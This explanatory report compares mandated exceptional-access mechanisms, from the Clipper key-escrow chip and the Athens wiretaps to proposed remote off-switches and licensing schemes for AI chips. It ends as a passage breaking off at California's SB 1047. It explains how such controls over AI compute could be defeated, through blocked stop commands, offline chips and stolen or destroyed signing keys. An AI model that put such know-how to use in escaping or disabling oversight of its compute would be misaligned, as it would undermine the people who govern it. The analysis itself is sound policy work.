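# Which mandated AI safety mechanisms give outsiders exceptional access, and which do not

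## What exceptional access means and why cryptographers object to it

Exceptional access is a legally required, permanently available way for someone other than a system's operator to get into the system without the operator's cooperation. The term comes from the policy debate over encryption, where it refers to access to the encrypted contents of a phone call, message or disk. The best-known form is key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of an encryption key so that authorised officials can decrypt the data. The United States government proposed a key escrow scheme in 1993, but cryptographers and industry fought it, and by 2000 the government had given up.

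The argument has returned with artificial intelligence. Laws and proposals would require a way to locate AI chips, meter their use or switch them off. They would also require developers to be able to stop their models and mark their output, and companies to report to authorities. Critics compare several of these measures to key escrow. Whether the comparison holds depends on who gains what power over whose system. In this report, the operator is whoever runs the chip, phone or model and is responsible for it. An outsider is anyone else, including a government, a vendor after the sale, or a thief. A credential is the secret key or login that lets its holder use a power over the system.

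### The Clipper chip

Key escrow began as a response to a $1,295 device for encrypting telephone calls that AT&T was about to sell. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, feared that wiretaps would stop working. *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026) recounts that the agency got the matter onto the incoming Clinton administration's agenda. The government responded in April 1993 by announcing Clipper, a tamper-resistant chip that would encrypt calls strongly but let officials decrypt them.

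The government copied a key that belonged to each chip, not to a person or a particular call. Denning and Smid (1994) describe the procedure in *Key Escrowing Today*. Smid managed the programme, and Denning had reviewed it as an outside expert. A secure facility wrote onto each chip an identifier, an 80-bit key unique to that chip, and an 80-bit "family" key common to all chips. It also split the unique key into two components that could be combined by exclusive-or to restore it. Exclusive-or compares two strings bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) stressed that either component alone was worthless. One set of components went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and the other to the Automated Systems Division of the Treasury.

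For each call, the two telephones agreed on a fresh session key. Each chip then sent the other a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which in outline had this form:

LEAF = E_family( E_unique(session key) ‖ chip identifier ‖ checksum )

Here E_k means encryption under the key k, and ‖ means joining strings end to end. The inner parts take up 80, 32 and 16 bits, 128 in all. The person at the other end could not extract the session key from this field. Its only purpose was to send the key, under two layers of encryption, where anyone listening with a warrant could intercept it.

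An agency with a lawful wiretap fed the intercepted call into a decrypting machine, which opened the outer layer with the family key and read the chip's identifier. The agency then sent both escrow agents the identifier and a certificate stating the legal authority for the wiretap and how long it ran. A government attorney also had to confirm that the wiretap was genuine. Officers from the two agents brought their key components to the machine, which rebuilt the unique key and used it to unlock the session key of each call. Denning and Smid give a target of two hours for the whole process once automated. When the authorisation expired, the agency had to erase the unique key and send both agents confirmation.

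The rules required that last step, erasure, but the cryptography did not enforce it. The chip kept using the same unique key, so any surviving copy could still have decrypted its calls, including old recordings.

NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* did not require federal agencies or private firms to buy the chip. The government relied on its purchasing power instead, and the Justice Department alone acquired 9,000 of the telephones. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze used a prototype card from the same family to show that people who did use the technology could still hide from the government. The checksum was only 16 bits long, so a program could try bogus access fields until the card accepted one, which would take about 42 minutes. That was too slow for a telephone call but fast enough for e-mail. The trick did not let anyone read another person's calls.

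Clipper failed for commercial and political reasons: the cost of special hardware when software could encrypt for almost nothing, a petition with more than 50,000 signatures, and the fear that foreign customers would not buy products whose keys the US government held. According to Monteiro, nobody ever found a flaw in Clipper that exposed encrypted data. Its history is therefore weak evidence of how often escrowed keys leak. In September 1994, Denning and Smid reported that the escrow agents had not yet released any operational key components.

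### Four objections

The technical case against escrow comes largely from one circle of cryptographers and security engineers. In 1997 they published a report on the risks of key recovery, key escrow and trusted third parties. In 2015, after FBI director James Comey and British prime minister David Cameron had called for access to encrypted messages, most of them wrote *Keys under doormats* with new co-authors (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015). The paper takes its definition from a 1996 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, in which access is exceptional when the situation was not "included within the intended bounds of the original transaction". If two people exchange a message on the understanding that only they will read it, exceptional access adds a reader they did not intend. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues say they do not object to lawful surveillance as such. They argue that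 nobody knows how to provide exceptional access safely at the scale of the internet.

According to the 2015 article, the 1997 report found that every escrow system needs secret keys that are extremely sensitive yet always available, because the police want quick and reliable access. The 1997 report concluded that this requirement increases the risk of exposure, makes software more complicated and raises costs for everyone. The 2015 article develops the point into separate objections, and the distinctions between them matter here because not all of them apply to other mechanisms.

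One objection concerns forward secrecy, the practice of negotiating a new key for each exchange and destroying it straight afterwards. An intruder who breaks into a server protected this way can read traffic only from the break-in until someone notices, because the keys to earlier messages no longer exist. Escrow requires keeping something that can open old messages, and whoever steals it can read the archive. Abelson and colleagues conclude that all known methods of third-party escrow are incompatible with forward secrecy. They describe a related problem with authenticated encryption, in which a single key both hides a message and proves who sent it. An escrow agent with a copy of that key can forge messages as well as read them.

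The objection best supported by engineering experience is that exceptional access adds complexity. Each new feature can interact with the others in unintended ways, and exceptional access would have to work across products from hundreds of thousands of developers. It would also work in secret, which makes it harder to test. Governments have already required built-in wiretapping functions in telephone networks, and when the NSA examined switches built to meet such requirements, it found security problems in every one that manufacturers had submitted.

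The stored credentials are also a valuable target, because anyone who steals a police key that opens everything gains the same access. Security engineers normally protect a secret of that value by keeping it offline or dividing it among several holders, as Clipper did, but Abelson and colleagues argue that the demand for rapid access rules out both. They point to the theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, where one institution's weakness harmed the many agencies that relied on it. This objection is strong against a system that must answer thousands of requests a day, but somewhat weaker if officials will accept a slow one.

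*Keys Under Doormats* suggests that the greatest obstacle may be the legal question of which governments get to use the access. Better cryptography would not solve the problems this raises. A British company whose messaging app has users in China might have to serve the Chinese police as well as the British. German firms might not buy a product whose keys are held in Washington when they could buy a local one that has no such keys. A phone maker would also need a way to check the credentials of thousands of police agencies around the world.

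Abelson and colleagues tolerate some spare keys because they are used inside one organisation under one legal system. For example, many companies keep copies of the keys to their employees' laptops, and an investigator who wants a bank trader's files can serve a legal order on the bank. As the operator, the bank can see the order, contest it and answer for what it hands over.

### The wiretaps in Athens

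Telephone networks also provide the best-documented case of abuse. Prevelakis and Spinellis (2007) reconstructed it in *The Athens Affair* from parliamentary depositions and technical records. Vodafone Greece ran its mobile network on Ericsson switches. Lawful interception on these switches had two parts. One, inside the switch, copied calls and sent the copies to a police line. The other was a management program in which staff entered each court order, so that an audit could match every active tap to a request. Vodafone had not bought the management program, but a software upgrade in early 2003 still installed the part that copied calls.

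In August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, unknown intruders planted software in the switches to call the tapping function directly. The software altered 29 separate blocks of Ericsson's code, kept its list of targets in memory hidden from the rest of the switch, and sent copies of the calls to a set of prepaid "shadow" phones. It also altered the commands technicians used to list running processes. The roughly 100 targets included the prime minister, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, and an employee of the US embassy. In January 2005 some text messages failed to arrive, Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate, and the rogue code was discovered in March. On this timeline the taps ran for about seven months, though Abelson and colleagues give ten.

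Athens was a failure of building a power meant for officials into a system, though not strictly of key escrow, since the intruders stole no escrowed key and calls crossed the core of the network unencrypted anyway. The operator had not ordered the interception capability, but it was present and worked without the layer that would have recorded who was using it. Spinellis notes that Blaze saw the case as proof that interception interfaces become inviting targets, while the security researcher Steven Bellovin agreed but put more weight on logging and procedure. Bellovin's emphasis suggests that the arrangement could be partly fixed, since working audits would have made the switch much harder to abuse unnoticed. But the intruders rewrote the switch's own software, and an audit that runs on a compromised machine can't be fully trusted. Nobody has established who the intruders were or whether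 they had help inside the company.

### Can a better design manage the risk?

*Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, takes a position between the two camps. It declines to say whether the law should require exceptional access. It agrees with critics that adding such access to an encryption scheme necessarily weakens security to some degree, but argues that the size of the loss, and whether the resulting security is acceptable, depend on the technical and operational details. It also argues that a potential flaw does not by itself rule an option out. The report concludes that the matter cannot be settled in the abstract, not that the risk is manageable, and it offers questions to ask about any concrete proposal. Several concern theft, including whether a stolen credential can be cancelled, whether anyone would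 notice its misuse, and how large the abuse could become.

Computer scientist Stefan Savage went further and published a design, *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk* (2018), which covers locked phones but not messages in transit. The phone stores a copy of its owner's passcode in a component that it can write to but cannot ordinarily read from. To retrieve the passcode, officials must physically hold the phone for an extended period and obtain the manufacturer's authorisation, and the phone displays a notice when it starts up. There is no central vault of passcodes, and someone who steals the manufacturer's credential must still seize a phone and wait. These requirements make mass surveillance impractical and secret surveillance difficult.

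Savage compared the remaining risk to the one manufacturers already carry in guarding the keys they use to sign software updates. Matthew Green, a cryptographer and co-author of the 2015 article, replied that a company uses its signing key far less often than it would use an unlocking key, perhaps once a month when it issues an update. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn added that more people would need access to the unlocking key, because there would be requests to handle throughout the day. Savage proposed requiring several people to act together and logging each use. Another researcher suggested processing requests in batches, about as often as companies issue software updates.

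A similar scheme by Ray Ozzie, a former Microsoft executive, showed that the procedure can contain a flaw that is easy to miss. Ozzie's phones would display a code for the police to send to the manufacturer, who would return an unlocking code. The cryptographer Eran Tromer noticed the flaw when he heard the idea presented. A criminal could steal a victim's phone, build a decoy that displays the same code, and let the police seize the decoy. The police would get the unlocking code from the manufacturer and type it into the decoy, which would transmit it to the criminal. According to Monteiro, Savage sketched remedies for this attack but did not work them into a complete protocol.

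The reply partly succeeds, because Savage's design does reduce what a thief gains. The claim that every master key opens everything is therefore too broad. But a company must still decide which requests are genuine, which raises difficulties over jurisdiction. Monteiro also cites the computer scientist Joan Feigenbaum's observation that nobody has shown safe access to be impossible. That is correct, but the lack of such a proof is an odd basis for a legal mandate.

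### Scanning without a key

In August 2021 Apple proposed that its phones check photographs on their way to the company's cloud storage against a list of known child-abuse images. The proposal gave nobody a key and relied on perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that stay the same when someone resizes or re-encodes a picture. This is a form of client-side scanning, in which software on the user's own device inspects content before encryption or after decryption and reports a match, while messages can remain encrypted from end to end.

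Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) still objected in *Bugs in our Pockets*. Eleven of the fourteen authors had also written *Keys under doormats*. *Bugs in our Pockets* argues that encrypting a message in transit protects little if the device has already searched it on someone else's behalf. Users cannot see what is on the list of targets, and only policy keeps a government from adding lawful material that it dislikes. A software update could extend the search from photographs to text or video. The scanner is also new code running on devices with many vulnerabilities, which criminals or a jealous partner might exploit.

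The paper distinguishes scanning from key escrow, calling it a change of phase that "requires a different analysis" from earlier disputes, and likens it to wiretapping in bulk. Some of its complaint is about security, but much of it concerns what happens when the system works as intended and the people who control the list change their minds. Monteiro concludes more broadly that opponents of exceptional access, who have mostly relied on the security argument, cannot rest their whole case on it. Even a perfectly secure access scheme would leave open whether officials ought to have that power. The same question applies to monitoring of AI workloads, where an owner's chips would report on what they are computing.

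Apple abandoned its plan, but the idea reappeared in a European Union proposal on child sexual abuse material. By early 2026 negotiators had removed the scanning requirement from the proposal, though some critics expected other provisions to bring it back.

### From reading data to stopping machines

In its narrow sense, exceptional access means reading encrypted data. Applying the term to AI requires a broader sense, in which an outsider can read, stop or change a system.

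AI chips are processors built for the large amounts of arithmetic that AI models require, and data centres hold thousands of them. A developer is a company that trains a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Many developers rent chips from a cloud provider, the company that owns the data centre, so the owner of a chip often has no involvement with the model running on it. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If a chip accepts only signed instructions, whoever holds the private key controls the chip. In attestation, the device itself signs a statement about its identity or state, such as which software it is running, and others can check the statement.

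"Keys Under Doormats" (2015) contains the beginnings of the wide sense of exceptional access, in which an outsider can do more than read data. It describes an escrow agent who can also forge messages. Its closing discussion compares guaranteed police access to a rule that every aircraft must be controllable from the ground. Such control would help against a hijacker, but nobody takes the proposal seriously because of its cost and risks. The analogy is about control, so it fits a switch on a chip better than a wiretap. But the article is about data, and extending its whole critique to machines that an outsider can stop is contested.

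Clipper threatened confidentiality, whereas a switch that lets a third party disable a chip threatens availability, the owner's ability to use the machine at all. This difference matters because a leaked secret cannot be made secret again, while a disabled chip can often be restarted. The objection from forward secrecy does not apply to a switch, which creates no store of past data for a thief to decrypt. Misuse of a switch is also easier to notice. The Cato Institute's *Has Ray Ozzie Solved Going Dark Problem* makes this point about signing keys: a thief who signs malicious software has to put it on a victim's device, where somebody may find it and revoke the key, while a thief who decrypts stolen data can do so without being noticed.

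However, noticing an outage does not prevent it. A credential that can stop one chip may be able to stop very many at once, and if those chips run a hospital's systems, the harm is done before anyone revokes the credential. The objections about complexity, concentrated credentials and competing governments do not depend on secrecy. The case against escrow therefore applies in part to some mechanisms, and one has to examine each mechanism to see which objections hold.

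### Four questions, tried on Clipper

The mechanisms differ in who holds the power, whether it lets the holder learn, stop or change something, whether the operator can refuse, and what someone who steals the credential gains.

Clipper gave outsiders the power to decrypt calls. NIST and the Treasury each held half of every chip's key, and the agency running the wiretap could use the key once both had released their halves. The phone's owner held no part of the key and had no role in the procedure.

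The scheme was meant to let officials learn what callers said. It gave them no way to cut off a call or disable a telephone.

The chip is the textbook case of exceptional access, but the law did not require anyone to use it. The standard was voluntary, so buyers could decline the chip, and the government hoped that the market would compel them to adopt it. Once they had bought it, they could no longer refuse access. According to Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, two chips had to exchange the access field before they could communicate, and the owner had no say in whether the agents released the key.

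A thief with only one escrow agent's disks would have had nothing useful. A thief with both components of one chip's key, the numbers needed to decrypt those components, the family key and the classified algorithm could have decrypted any intercepted or previously recorded call from that chip. With both agents' complete holdings, the same thief could have done this to every Clipper telephone in the country, and the owners could not have found out.

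## Remote disablement of chips by a third party

Remote disablement would let outsiders stop or slow a chip that someone else owns and runs, whereas the Clipper chip let them read what its owner had encrypted. Supporters of remote disablement mostly want it for AI chips, because an exporting government has little control over a chip once a buyer has taken it abroad. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, designs a switch to counter theft and diversion. The switch is also meant for an emergency in which a leading laboratory finds that a common way of building AI produces power-seeking systems capable of developing bioweapons.

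Remote disablement of chips by a third party is still a proposal. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty mechanisms by readiness and puts hardware off-switches among those that still need research. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread. In *'Kill switch'*, Sharma reports no widely documented case of NVIDIA, AMD or Intel acknowledging that it had remotely disabled customers' chips over an export violation.

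Engineers could build a remote "kill switch" in two ways, and debates about it often don't specify which. Under a stop-command design, the chip runs until it receives a signed order to stop. Under a licence design, it stops unless it keeps receiving signed permission to run. Someone who steals the signing key could shut down other people's chips under the first design, but under the second could keep chips running without the key holder's approval.

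### A chip that runs until someone stops it

In a stop-command design, the manufacturer stores a public key on the chip, and an authority, perhaps a government agency or the vendor, keeps the matching private key. To stop a chip, the authority writes a message with the chip's identifier, the order and a serial number, signs it and sends it over the internet. The chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages the chip, halts the processor if the signature is valid and the serial number is new. The serial number prevents anyone from resending a recorded stop order after the authority has switched the chip back on.

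A stop command is hard to deliver because it has to cross the owner's network, and an owner who expects it can block it or keep the chip offline. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that no "stop" signal is reliable, because the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the chip. The authority also may not know where a smuggled chip is. A stop command therefore works poorly against smugglers and best against owners who keep their machines online and install updates, such as a hospital or university.

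If the authority's servers fail, the owners' chips keep working, but the authority can't disable any of them until it repairs the servers.

The harm from a stop order also depends on whether anyone can reverse it. A second signed message can undo a halt in firmware, but blowing a chip's internal fuses is permanent. Petrie and colleagues allow for such fuses as a response to someone physically breaking into the chip's enclosure, and they keep that circuit separate from the part that handles communication so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A legislature that wanted a stop command would be wise to require the same separation.

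### A chip that stops without a fresh licence

Petrie reverses the default. His chip works like a train whose brakes come on when the driver lets go of the handle. It contains thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, and each block goes through the same cycle:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the logic that it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, and the chip sends it out, probably through its owner's network.
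3. The authoriser, the party that holds the private key, signs a licence for that nonce and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the allowance rises by a set amount.
5. Each operation that the block handles reduces the allowance by one. At zero the block stops until another licence arrives.

Each licence fits only one nonce, so an owner can't reuse an old licence. Petrie estimates the chance that a new nonce matches one already licensed at about 1 in 10²⁵. Multiplying out his inputs (a thousand blocks on each of a million chips, two licences a day, five years) gives a chance ten times smaller, but the difference doesn't matter in practice.

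Each block controls a simple function that the chip needs in order to work. For example, a block might route data left or right according to the first bit of its address. An owner who wants to run the chip without a licence has to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic next to them, whereas attackers in most security problems need to succeed only once. Petrie estimates 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors. Ansari thinks 40,000 is barely enough once designers add protection against attackers who measure a circuit's power use or disturb its voltage.

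Petrie had earlier proposed putting the check in firmware on chips' existing security hardware. That would be quicker to deploy, but a physical attacker would have to break only one place instead of thousands.

A licence doesn't need a constant connection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that a chip can check its licence offline and that the operator can have renewals delivered by hand. The chip also doesn't have to shut off when its licence expires. Ansari describes a RAND proposal that would reduce performance to 1% instead, though for most users that would amount to a shutdown. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues for graduated slowing, partly because a complete stop also disrupts other work that shares the system.

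### What a three-day outage does

A licence design makes every chip depend on the authoriser's servers. Suppose that 100,000 chips run on 30-day licences, that renewals fall evenly across the month, and that operators renew on the day a licence runs out. About 3,333 licences then expire every day. If the servers go down for three days, about 10,000 chips stop. In general:

chips stopped = N × D / L

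N is the number of chips, D is the length of the outage and L is the length of a licence. The formula applies to outages no longer than a licence. With daily licences, which Petrie assumes in one of his designs, the same three-day outage would stop all 100,000 chips.

Longer licences reduce this risk, but they delay enforcement. An authoriser who learns that a smuggler has a chip can only refuse the next renewal. With 30-day licences, the chip keeps working for another 15 days on average, and 30 at most.

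If every operator renews its licence a week before expiry, a three-day outage stops none of the chips in this example. Petrie recommends licences that last long enough for engineers to restore contact, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as backups.

Under his own design, however, the figure of 10,000 is too low. The allowance returns to zero whenever a chip powers on, so a chip that restarts during the outage stops working, regardless of how much of its licence remained. If 1% of chips restart each day, that adds about 2,700 to the figure. The allowance also counts operations, not days, so the busiest chips run out first.

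Large AI jobs increase the disruption because they run on many chips at once. If the 10,000 stopped chips were spread at random, more than half of all eight-chip servers would contain at least one, and a training run on a thousand chips would almost certainly lose some. An operator could reduce the number of affected servers by renewing all the chips in a server together, but any affected server would then stop completely.

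### What a stolen key is worth

Someone who steals the key to a stop-command system can stop every reachable chip that accepts the key. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems among the machines that use its processors. The authority could cancel the stolen key, but only if the chips accept a replacement and the authority reaches them before the thief does.

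A thief who copies the private licence-signing key can issue unlimited valid licences. The thief can run smuggled chips indefinitely but can't stop anyone else's, because the real authoriser still has the key and can keep issuing licences. Legitimate owners might never know about the theft. It mainly harms the government that wanted the restriction. The harm is hard to repair in Petrie's design because the public key is hardwired to protect it from tampering, so nobody can replace it after manufacture. Once the private key is stolen, the off-switch is useless on every chip built to trust that key. Petrie therefore proposes different keys for different batches of chips.

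An attacker who destroys the licence-signing key does more damage than one who copies it. If no copy survives, no chip can ever get another licence, and all of them stop permanently. Petrie proposes keeping several encrypted backups in different places. But each backup is another copy that could be stolen, and the authoriser has the same problem as an escrow agent, who must keep a secret safe and always have it ready. An intruder who took over the licensing service without stealing or destroying the key could also withhold renewals and demand a ransom.

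The two keys also differ in how often they would be used. An authority might never issue a stop command, so it could keep that key offline and split it among several people. The licence-signing key would produce two billion signatures a day, by Petrie's figures of a million chips, a thousand blocks on each chip and two licences a day for each block. One objection to phone-unlocking keys is that a company would use them far more often than its software-signing key. That objection is much stronger here, unless designers find a way to approve licences in bulk. Officials could still divide the licence-signing key, but computers would have to do the signing, and an intruder could attack those computers.

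### Who decides, and whether the owner can refuse

Petrie does not specify who would decide which chips run, but mentions national regulators or the members of an international agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a central authority decide. Each chip would have a fixed budget of computation, and governments or international bodies could halt AI development by declining to renew these budgets. A vendor could also control which chips run, and vendors that sign their chips' firmware already have close to that power.

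Both designs let outsiders stop a chip, and in their basic form they reveal little. The authoriser learns from renewals that a chip is in use, and roughly how heavily, but not what it computes. Petrie acknowledges that sending out about 10 kilobytes of nonces may worry data centres that keep their machines off the internet for security, because the owner must trust that the random-looking numbers contain no stolen data.

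Later versions could give the authoriser more power, however. Petrie suggests that they might license a chip only for particular models or approved workloads, and that the blocks might keep a tamper-resistant record of what the chip computed. The authoriser would then judge the owner's work as well as permit the chip to run, and would need to know much more about that work.

An owner can often defeat a stop command by blocking the message, but cannot get around a licence requirement without attacking the hardware. The chip soon stops working if the owner stops requesting licences or the authoriser stops issuing them. If a law required such licences, they would count as exceptional access in the wide sense, as a standing power to stop a system against its operator's will. They are almost the reverse of a back door, though, because the owner sends out a request and brings the licence back in,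 and the outsider never enters the owner's system.

### Which objections to escrow survive

The objection from forward secrecy does not apply, although one of Petrie's variants closely resembles Clipper in form. As a precaution against quantum computers, which might break the usual signature methods, he suggests adding some blocks that each share a secret 256-bit key with the authoriser. The authoriser would then hold a database of secret keys for chips that other people own, much as NIST and the Treasury did under Clipper. A thief who copied the database could forge licences for those blocks but could not use it to read any of the owners' data.

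Complexity remains a problem, but a smaller one, because a block only has to check a signature and keep count, which is far simpler than giving police access to encrypted products. Petrie concedes that a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate work, and nobody can patch a flaw in a circuit after the factory has made it. He expects the methods chip designers use to check their other circuits to be enough. The closer precedent for a stop command is the unaudited wiretapping function that intruders abused in Athens, because a stop function that nobody has used for years offers an intruder a similar opportunity.

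A stop-command key carries the full danger of a concentrated credential. Copying a licence key mostly threatens the policy, while destroying it threatens the owners. With either type of key, owners risk losing the use of their machines, not their secrets. Critics of escrow worried about undetected theft, and that risk remains only for a copied licence key, because the extra chips it keeps running may be in a warehouse that no inspector knows about.

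Deciding which governments get the power is harder with remote disablement than with key escrow. An escrow agent can in principle serve the police of several countries, because one agency can read a message without preventing another from reading it. But a chip either runs or stops, so two governments that disagree about whether to disable a customer's chips cannot both get what they want.

### Washington, Beijing and NVIDIA

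This last objection was soon tested in practice. In May 2025 a bipartisan group of US lawmakers proposed that chipmakers build location verification into exported AI chips. In July, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Takes Firm Stance Against Kill Switches & Backdoors in AI Chips*, a Chinese agency alleged that there were already back doors in NVIDIA's H20, a relatively weak chip made for sale in China within US export rules. China's cybersecurity regulator summoned the company to explain, and TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that NVIDIA firmly denied the charge. President Trump later said that he would allow exports of the more powerful H200, but analysts doubted whether the Chinese authorities would let companies buy it. Clipper's critics had feared losing foreign customers, and suspicion alone was enough to cause NVIDIA trouble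 in China.

NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published the company's reply on 5 August. He wrote that its chips have no kill switches or back doors and should not have any. He compared a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the parking brake, in case the dealer decides the owner shouldn't be driving.

The car comparison fits a stop command well, since a thief who took the remote could stop cars all over town. Under a licence design, the dealer would stamp a new driving permit every month. Someone who stole the stamp could drive as much as they liked but could not stop other people's cars. In both cases, the buyer could fairly complain that they had paid for the car but still needed the dealer's permission to use it.

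Other parts of the post are weaker. NVIDIA cites flaws in Clipper that could let malicious parties tamper with it, but the flaw that Blaze found let users hide from the government and didn't expose anyone else's calls. NVIDIA also condemns "secret" back doors and controls that work without the user's knowledge, but Petrie has published his design, and Petrie and colleagues want theirs to be open source so that every party can inspect it. Publishing a design means it isn't secret, but doesn't give the owner a choice. NVIDIA is therefore right to distinguish a kill switch from a phone's "remote wipe", which the owner controls. The company has since released opt-in software that shows data-centre operators where their chips are. The software can't disable the chips, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*.

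In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), policy researcher Dean Ball makes a similar charge against a different mechanism, on-chip hardware that examines computations for signs of malicious use. He calls it "a government-mandated security vulnerability" at the least, and at worst a way for government to watch all AI computing on those chips. He cites the precedent of hackers linked to China who got into American telephone networks, partly through wiretapping functions that the law required. This is a strong argument against hardware that inspects workloads. The surveillance objection does not apply to a switch that only checks a licence, since it gives an intruder nothing to watch. But a stop command would still be a vulnerability, as would a licensing service that an attacker could shut down.

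Ball's other argument, which bears more directly on disablement, is that further chip controls will give rival countries more reason to build their own chips, after which the controls will no longer work as a tool of foreign policy. Ansari shares the worry about timing, because the mechanisms depend on a few firms making nearly all advanced chips, and that may no longer be true by the time the controls are ready.

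In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues discussed remote enforcement for cases in which AI might cause a catastrophe. As Ansari reports, they called the idea "highly speculative" and "unproven", and warned that corrupt or oppressive policymakers could misuse the tools of compute governance.

Ansari writes that the principal objection to remote disablement is "political, not technical". A single authority that could switch off other countries' chips would have leverage that many states would refuse to accept. He contrasts this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites with the consent of member states and cannot shut down a reactor remotely. He is probably right about what would prevent a treaty, but he plays down the engineering problems. Outages and destroyed keys would be dangerous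 even if every government fully trusted the authoriser, and Ansari rates the technology as still needing research.

### Dividing the switch among governments

The usual answer to the political objection is to require several parties to act together. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a licence might need signatures from all or most of a group of governments, or alternatively from any one of them. These options have very different effects, because in a licence design a government stops a chip by refusing to sign. With five governments, the possibilities include:

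| Signatures needed for a licence | Governments that must refuse to stop a chip | Keys a thief needs to run chips freely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 5 |

If a licence needs t signatures out of n, then n − t + 1 governments can stop the chip by refusing to sign, and a thief needs t keys to keep it running. Lowering t therefore protects owners better against refusals but makes the switch easier to defeat. Ansari suggests that requiring all or a majority of the governments to approve could reduce any single party's control over the switch. This is true of a majority rule, but a unanimity rule lets any one government stop the chip by refusing, and a server failure in any of the five countries has the same effect.

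Dividing a stop-command key is simpler. If three of five governments must sign a stop order, no single government can issue one, and a thief has to steal three parts of the key. Collecting three signatures may delay the order, and smugglers can still block it.

Either way, the outsiders keep the power but share it among themselves. Sharing may help an owner a good deal if the owner's government is one of the signatories, since that government can object on the owner's behalf. Under majority rule, however, the other signatories can outvote it. Nobody has built a prototype of multiparty approval for training runs. Ansari lists as open questions who would choose the signatories and what should happen when one does not respond.

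### Rules fixed on the chip

Another approach tries to do without an authority that decides case by case. Petrie and colleagues propose devices called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each is a sealed enclosure containing one or more AI chips and a second processor, called a guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chips and the outside world and can read all the data and instructions passing between them. It can sign statements about how the owner uses the chips, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train, without revealing the details. If its firmware contains rules, it can also block work that breaks them.

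In David Dalrymple's original version of the idea, several states would agree on the rules, and the chip would apply them without reporting to anyone. The rules would also limit future rules, so that no later update could add surveillance. This design would have removed the outsider's day-to-day power. In the 2025 report, Dalrymple and his three co-authors conclude that it is probably infeasible, at least at first.

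A chip can't detect what its user intends. A search for weaknesses in a computer system looks the same whether the user means to repair them or exploit them. Many of the properties that would make a model safe are also too loosely defined for a machine to check. Limiting which rules could be added later would be harder still. Engineers would need a formal language in which to define terms such as "kill switch" or "backdoor", and a bottom layer of firmware that enforced those definitions and that nobody could change. That firmware would have to be almost perfect from the start. Even then, Petrie and colleagues doubt that the people with the power to set the rules would agree to limit that power.

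If outsiders can update the rules, they regain much of their power. The report suggests that the guarantee processor might block the chip unless its owner installs a firmware update every three months or so. Whoever signs the updates could then stop chips by withholding one, as with a licence, and could also change what the chips may do. A thief who stole the update-signing key would gain more power than under any other design here. The guarantee processor can read everything that enters or leaves the AI chip, so malicious firmware could copy an owner's data, alter the rules or stop the machine. The thief would still have to get the firmware onto the device, and owners would have a chance to spot malicious changes if the code were open source. Even so, this design is much closer to key escrow than an off-switch that only checks licences is. Petrie and colleagues would require several states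 to sign each update, which makes the theft harder but doesn't reduce what a successful thief could do.

They also consider a guaranteed minimum "baseline ruleset" to which a chip would revert if its licence or rules expired. Small clusters of chips could always keep running, as could specific workloads that the authorities had approved in advance. A hospital's scanners might then keep working even if the authority refused to renew a licence or an outage prevented renewal. This would put some uses beyond the authority's reach. But the authority could hardly force an update on owners who were content with the old baseline, so a loophole in it might stay open for as long as the chips lasted.

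Petrie and colleagues conclude that the best way to keep the spirit of Dalrymple's idea is probably to leave out forced updates and use the guarantee processor only for verification. Owners might also bind themselves to a rule for a fixed period, provided their rivals do the same. An outsider could then ask an owner to prove how a chip has been used, but could not switch the chip off. A government that disliked the answer, or got none, would have to act against the owner by ordinary means such as fines, trade restrictions or inspections.

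## Shutdown capability held by the developer, as in California's SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required AI developers to be able to shut down their own models, whereas chip off-switches would let an outsider stop a machine that someone else runs. State senator Scott Wiener proposed the bill on 7 February 2024, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI laws. The legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Legislative staff called its shutdown duty a "kill switch", and opponents argued that the duty would make it harder for companies to publish their models. The duty changed several times in the legislature, and the objection fits some versions much better than others.

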